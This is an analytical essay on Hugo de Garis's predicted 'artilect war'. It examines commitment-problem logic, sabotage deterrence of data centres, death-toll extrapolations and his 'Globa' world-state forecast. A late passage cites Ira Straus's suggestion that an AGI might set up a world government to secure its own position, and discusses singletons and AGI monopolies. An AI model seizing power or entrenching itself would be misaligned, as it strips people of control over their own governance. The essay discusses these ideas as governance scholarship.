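In the 2008 paper, de Garis explains the war by arguing that the Terrans cannot wait, because once artilects and advanced Cyborgs exist, humans will lose any fight against them. The Terrans therefore plan to seize power and kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs while they still can. The Cosmists, having reasoned the same way, are already armed and hit back at once.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, a term that James Fearon made standard in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The Cosmists may sincerely promise to stop, but they cannot prove that they will still keep the promise when they are stronger. Suppose that the Terrans would win a war today with probability p and a war in ten years with probability q. Let c be the cost of the war to them, as a share of everything they want to save. Fighting now is worth p − c. If they wait, they can expect to keep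 only what their strength will then secure, which is roughly q. They attack when

p − q > c.

With p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, they would attack even if they expected the war to kill three-quarters of humanity.

Inspection affects q, the Terrans' chance of winning if they wait. If inspectors could always find an artilect project a year before it was finished, and the Terrans needed a month to shut it down, waiting would barely reduce their chance of winning, and they would have no reason to attack. If the builders could finish before anyone found them, the Terrans would again have a reason to attack. The size of the building matters so much because inspectors could notice a large cooling plant before the project was finished, but would have no such warning of a project housed in a container.

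De Garis's Terrans also make the problem worse by planning to exterminate their opponents. A Cosmist who expects to be killed either way gains nothing by giving up his research. Present-day proposals for using force mostly target buildings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Scher and colleagues work, wants the United States and China to be ready to bomb data centres in countries that defy a treaty. He would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*. Terrans rank the dangers in much the same way. But under Yudkowsky's policy, a government that knows the treaty's limit can avoid attack by staying below it.

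Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar logic to rival states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They describe a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that sees a rival nearing a decisive lead sabotages the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Fear of sabotage is meant to discourage every state from seeking such a lead. The state that is behind faces the same closing window as de Garis's Terrans, and its rival is in the position of the Cosmists. Wrecking a data centre would do the attacker far less harm than fighting a world war, so c is smaller and an attack is more tempting, unless the victim is likely to retaliate. The deterrent works only against projects that a rival can find.

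### Billions of deaths

De Garis takes his death toll from a graph of major wars, with 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extends the trend to the late 21st century and gets billions of deaths. If the toll kept growing at its average annual rate from 1815 to 1945, a major war in 2090 would indeed kill between 4 and 17 billion people. The upper figure is well above the world's expected population.

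The result depends heavily on the first data point, the death toll of the Napoleonic Wars. Historians who count civilians usually put it at several million. Starting from 5 million, the same method gives between 650 million and 2.8 billion deaths. De Garis also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864. With that included, the toll did not rise between the 1860s and the First World War. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, and three chosen data points cannot show whether that is a pause or a lasting change.

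Estimates for existing weapons support his figure better. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine after soot blocked sunlight. A war on the scale de Garis describes is therefore possible without any of the weapons he imagines. But the estimate assumes that both sides fire most of their warheads, and Terrans and Cosmists who lived in the same cities would have little reason to fire them.

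### The peaceful endings he rejected

De Garis considered eight ways humanity might escape catastrophe and found none of them probable. He gave proper arguments against some of them. He said the Terrans could not win quickly by killing a few million Cosmists, because the Cosmists would be the first to see the conflict coming and would have time to prepare. He also argued that setbacks would not make Cosmism die out, because a few hundred determined people could still finish the work, though this argument is weaker if the work needs a chip industry. He doubted that an older and greater artilect from elsewhere in the universe would rescue humanity, because it would probably find the new artilects more interesting.

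Elsewhere he mostly asserts rather than argues. He calls it "definitely a plausible scenario" that people get used to artilects, which then ignore humanity and leave the planet, but he rejects it because he thinks no responsible Terran leader would accept the risk. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that artilects built in space might die out or destroy one another. However, the risk alone does not make a peaceful outcome unlikely. He would also have to show that the Terran leaders could recognise the danger in time and had the power to act on it.

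De Garis is inconsistent about whether Earth could stop a space colony of Cosmists. In one of his peaceful endings, the Cosmists escape and build artilects that then leave the solar system. He says this ending "might just be the one that happens in reality", but he still thinks it unlikely, because billions of people on Earth would out-invent a few hundred fugitives and could send missiles that accelerate faster than a human body can bear. In his war scenario, though, the same few hundred people stay hidden long enough to develop a weapon better than anything on Earth.

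The list includes no outcome in which governments agree on a limit, inspect one another and keep to the limit for decades. Scher and colleagues believe that their version of such an agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will does not yet exist.

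## The world state he called Globa, and why he doubted it could keep the peace

Two of de Garis's main reasons for expecting a ban to fail, military rivalry and defecting exporters, exist only because the world is divided into separate states. But in an essay summarising his second book, *Multis and Monos*, de Garis (2011) argued that a democratic world state, "Globa", could exist by about the middle of the century. He expected the quarrel over artilects to grow dangerous over the same period, and he was far from sure that Globa would survive it.

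### From faster internet to a world parliament

His argument starts from the claim that internet speed doubles every year, which would multiply it by about a billion in thirty years and about a trillion (2^40) in forty. Everyone on Earth could then receive every country's broadcasts as life-size 3D images, with the emotional force of a meeting in person.

A common language comes next. A child in the 2020s notices that 60% of programmes are in English and decides to learn it. A minister in a small country also notices and starts broadcasting in English as well as the national language. The share rises to 70%, which persuades more children to learn English and more ministers to broadcast in it. Once people can understand one another, they compare customs and drop the ones that seem inferior. De Garis calls people who have absorbed several cultures "multis" and people who know only one "monos".

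Meanwhile, satellites beam free lessons, from kindergarten to doctoral level, to cheap receivers that poor people can buy on the black market. As they educate themselves and join the middle class, they demand a say in government, and the last dictatorships fall. Democracies do not fight one another, so war ends. Regional blocs such as the EU keep merging to stay competitive until a single bloc covers the planet.

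Globa would have a constitution, a president, a parliament, courts, police, an army, taxes, health insurance and a currency called the "Globo". De Garis wanted it to scrap nuclear weapons, ban the arms trade, end poverty, manage migration and raw materials, and put happiness ahead of wealth. He expected the trillion dollars a year that states were spending on arms to pay for much of this. His list of tasks also includes "globist propaganda", although he had looked forward to the end of nationalist brainwashing.

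Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* traces similar visions of global order back to the First World War. They were held by transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human beings radically. Unlike most such planners, de Garis gives a date and the trends behind it, which makes his plan easier to check.

### Speeds, votes and borders since 2011

Internet speeds have grown much more slowly than de Garis assumed. Jakob Nielsen, a web-design researcher who has tracked his own connections since 1983, finds growth of about 50% a year. Over forty years, that multiplies speed by 11 million, about a hundred-thousandth of the trillionfold increase de Garis assumed. The shortfall hardly matters, because people can already watch almost anything from almost anywhere, and this has not made them noticeably less attached to their countries. In 2016 the British, who already had good internet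 connections and spoke English, the supposed global language, voted to leave the EU.

The snowballing growth of English that de Garis predicted has not happened either. He expected its share of websites to climb from 60%, but the survey firm W3Techs finds it on about half. The minister in his story could now use automatic translation to reach foreign viewers without anybody learning a language. His prediction about black-market receivers was more accurate. Iranians have smuggled in tens of thousands of terminals for Starlink, an American satellite network, and Iran's parliament voted in 2025 to punish people who use them.

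De Garis also noticed a division that has since become central to Western politics, between people at home in several cultures ("multis") and people attached to one ("monos"). He assumed that the multis would win partly by looking down on the monos, whom he compared to "country-bumpkins", and he suggested that supporters of Globa might jeer at national anthems. Such contempt would probably drive more people to nationalism.

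His forecast of a fully democratic world within 40 years assumes that two more countries become democracies each year. His figures match a count that Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, published in the same month as his essay. It listed 115 of 194 countries as electoral democracies, leaving 79 that were not. There had been 69 electoral democracies in 1989, so the average gain was about two a year. But nearly all of that gain came before 1996, about 15 years before he wrote, and the number had fallen since 2005, when it was 123.

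Democracy has since declined. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which defines democracy somewhat differently, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024. Autocracies were in the majority for the first time in over twenty years, and they governed 72% of the world's people. The money that would fund Globa's good works is also going to armed forces, on which states spent $2.7 trillion in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

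The merging of blocs has mostly stalled. The EU has admitted no new members since Croatia in 2013, and Britain left in 2020. Half the members of the South American union that de Garis mentioned suspended their membership in 2018, and Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025. African governments launched a continental free-trade area in 2021, but they kept control of their own armies.

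De Garis thought the United States would have to merge with the rest of the Americas, or with the EU, to join a "billion club" of China, India and the EU. The EU has about 450 million people, so it is too small for the club. The United States has about 340 million, but its companies build the most capable AI models. In 2025 it put new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and the EU. A world state may still form, but the trends de Garis used to date it have not continued.

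### Four roles for one government

The role de Garis gave the world state in the artilect story changed over time. In the 1990 essay, he doubted that a state able to enforce a worldwide ban would exist within 20 to 50 years. He added that the artilect question alone was a strong reason to create a "skeleton world government" within a generation. At this stage, he saw the government as a way to prevent the conflict.

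In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis described Globa as a state with a court to settle international disputes and an armed force to carry out its rulings. He promised that it would "banish major wars" and called this vision techno-optimism, in contrast to the techno-pessimism of the artilect war. He thought Globa unlikely within a few decades, and probably not before 2050. In a 2008 paper he considered a global government likely by mid-century, and described the Terrans seizing it in a worldwide coup and using it to purge the Cosmists and Cyborgs. In 2011 he feared a "global civil war" that Globa might be too weak to prevent.

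The coup and the civil war are easy to reconcile, because a coup that half succeeds often starts a civil war. In July 1936 rebel Spanish officers took some cities but failed to take Madrid and Barcelona, and the fighting lasted almost three years. The skeleton government could come before both, if states created it to enforce a ban and each camp then tried to control it. The dates are also close, since "not before 2050" and "about the middle of the century" could both mean the 2050s.

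De Garis's 2001 promise that Globa would banish major wars is harder to defend. He expected the largest war of all, the artilect war, late in the century, when by his own dates Globa might well exist. If it did, it would not have banished major wars. The 2008 paper has a similar problem. It describes the American and Chinese defence ministries racing to build cleverer robot soldiers, then a few pages later has a single government ruling the planet. Both can happen only if the rivalry ends before that government forms, which would remove what de Garis considered the hardest obstacle to a ban.

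Two of Globa's expected achievements would also make the war less likely. If it scrapped nuclear weapons and ended the arms trade, neither camp would start with the means to kill billions. And if shared media led billions of people to "adopt the same set of ideas", it would be odd for them to split almost evenly over the most important idea of the century. De Garis could answer that Americans in 1861 shared a language, a religion and a constitution and still fought a civil war, but that would imply that cultural convergence, his basis for Globa, offers little protection against war.

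### Why elections might not settle it

His doubt about Globa is most convincing if it rests on the point that a world state would end rivalry between states but not a disagreement that runs through every population. Terrans and Cosmists would live on the same streets and vote in the same elections. The rule that democracies do not fight one another would not help them, because it applies to wars between states.

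Elections usually keep such disagreements peaceful because the losers can win next time and reverse the decision, as with a vote on taxes. Terrans who lost a vote on artilects could not count on that chance, since the artilects might exist before the next election. Cosmists who lost could be more patient, because a later parliament could lift a ban. A democratic Globa would therefore be fairly safe while a ban was in force, but in serious danger as soon as a Cosmist party won.

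Something similar happened in the United States over slavery. After Abraham Lincoln was elected in November 1860, seven southern states declared that they had left the Union before he even took office the following March. They feared they were losing control of the federal government for good.

A world state would also make a coup more rewarding. If Terrans seized power in one of today's countries, Cosmists elsewhere would be out of their reach. In Globa, the same coup would capture the only legal army, and the losers would have no foreign country to flee to. A constitution could lower the danger by requiring, for example, that three successive parliaments vote to lift a ban before anyone could build an artilect. De Garis included a constitution in his list of institutions, but he proposed no such safeguard in the essay.

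### Strong enough to last, and strong enough to oppress

Theorists of world government mostly think about wars between states. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that two pressures push humanity towards a single state. Weapons become more destructive, which makes it harder for separate states to live with the risk of war. People and nations also struggle for recognition as equals, which they can enjoy securely only under a common authority. Wendt thought this might take a century or two, so a bad decade for democracy weakens his argument much less than it weakens de Garis's. But recognition would not satisfy a Cosmist, because a world state could grant him every right of a citizen and still forbid him to build the thing he wants, a machine far more intelligent than humans.

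In an essay for the peace group CWPS (2025), Ira Straus writes that philosophers have long defended a federal world government as the only lasting alternative to extinction by ever deadlier technology. He also suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most mental work as well as people can, might set up a world government itself, both to stabilise the world and to secure its own position. This would reverse de Garis's order of events, in which the world state comes first, and a Terran would regard it as losing the war.

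In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Globa would govern the whole world but would not be a singleton, because Terrans could overthrow it from inside.

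Making Globa that strong would raise an old objection to world government. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that it would collapse. He argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that dictatorships weaken when their subjects and leaders can see foreign countries doing better, and that a world dictatorship would have no foreign countries to be compared with. If de Garis's Terrans won their coup, they would run a world dictatorship and would begin by killing millions of its own citizens.

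Even without a world state, power could become concentrated enough for someone to dominate the world. *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance*, a January 2026 essay from Imagining the Digital Future, quotes a warning to a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The warning was that if AGI stayed in the hands of a few countries or companies, they could gain a monopoly over intelligence and industry and undermine democratic institutions.

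### What a skeleton would need

The international AI bodies of 2026 have far less power than the skeleton government de Garis wanted in 1990. The UN's scientific panel can only advise. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but the treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves out national defence. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, mainly to spread the technology and coordinate rules for it.

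In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders went further, suggesting that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is another useful model. It has 193 member states and a staff of inspectors, but no army, parliament or currency. In July 2023 it confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. Inspection does not stop everyone, however, since Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would need much more power over chips and research than the chemical inspectors have over factories, but it would not need global health insurance. The skeleton of 1990 is therefore a more realistic answer to the artilect problem than the complete state of 2011.

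Some writers see a minimal form of shared governance as the start of a larger one. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) describes four levels of shared governance on a path to 2100, with closer cooperation between regulators as the first practical step.

Dan Faggella, who heads the AI research firm Emerj, shares de Garis's view that world order and advanced AI are a single problem. He interviewed de Garis for a podcast, *AGI and International Conflict and Coordination* (Faggella, 2020). In *The International Governance of AI*, Faggella expects very powerful AI and enhanced human minds between about 2040 and 2060. He cites de Garis's "gigadeath" in warning that a war in that period could end humanity, and sums up the choice as "We unite or we fight." He wants an international body to keep an agreed map of the futures humanity prefers, and to detect governments that stockpile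 or recklessly develop the technology. He concedes that such unity may be impossible without a war, and perhaps even after one.

Faggella mainly has in mind countries and organisations that compete for power, and he assumes that people always act in their own interest. This fits the American and Chinese governments better than it fits a committed Cosmist. His international body would come into conflict with the Cosmists early on, because it would have to decide whether its map of preferable futures should include artilects. Faggella thinks agreement on such a map is "probably impossible".
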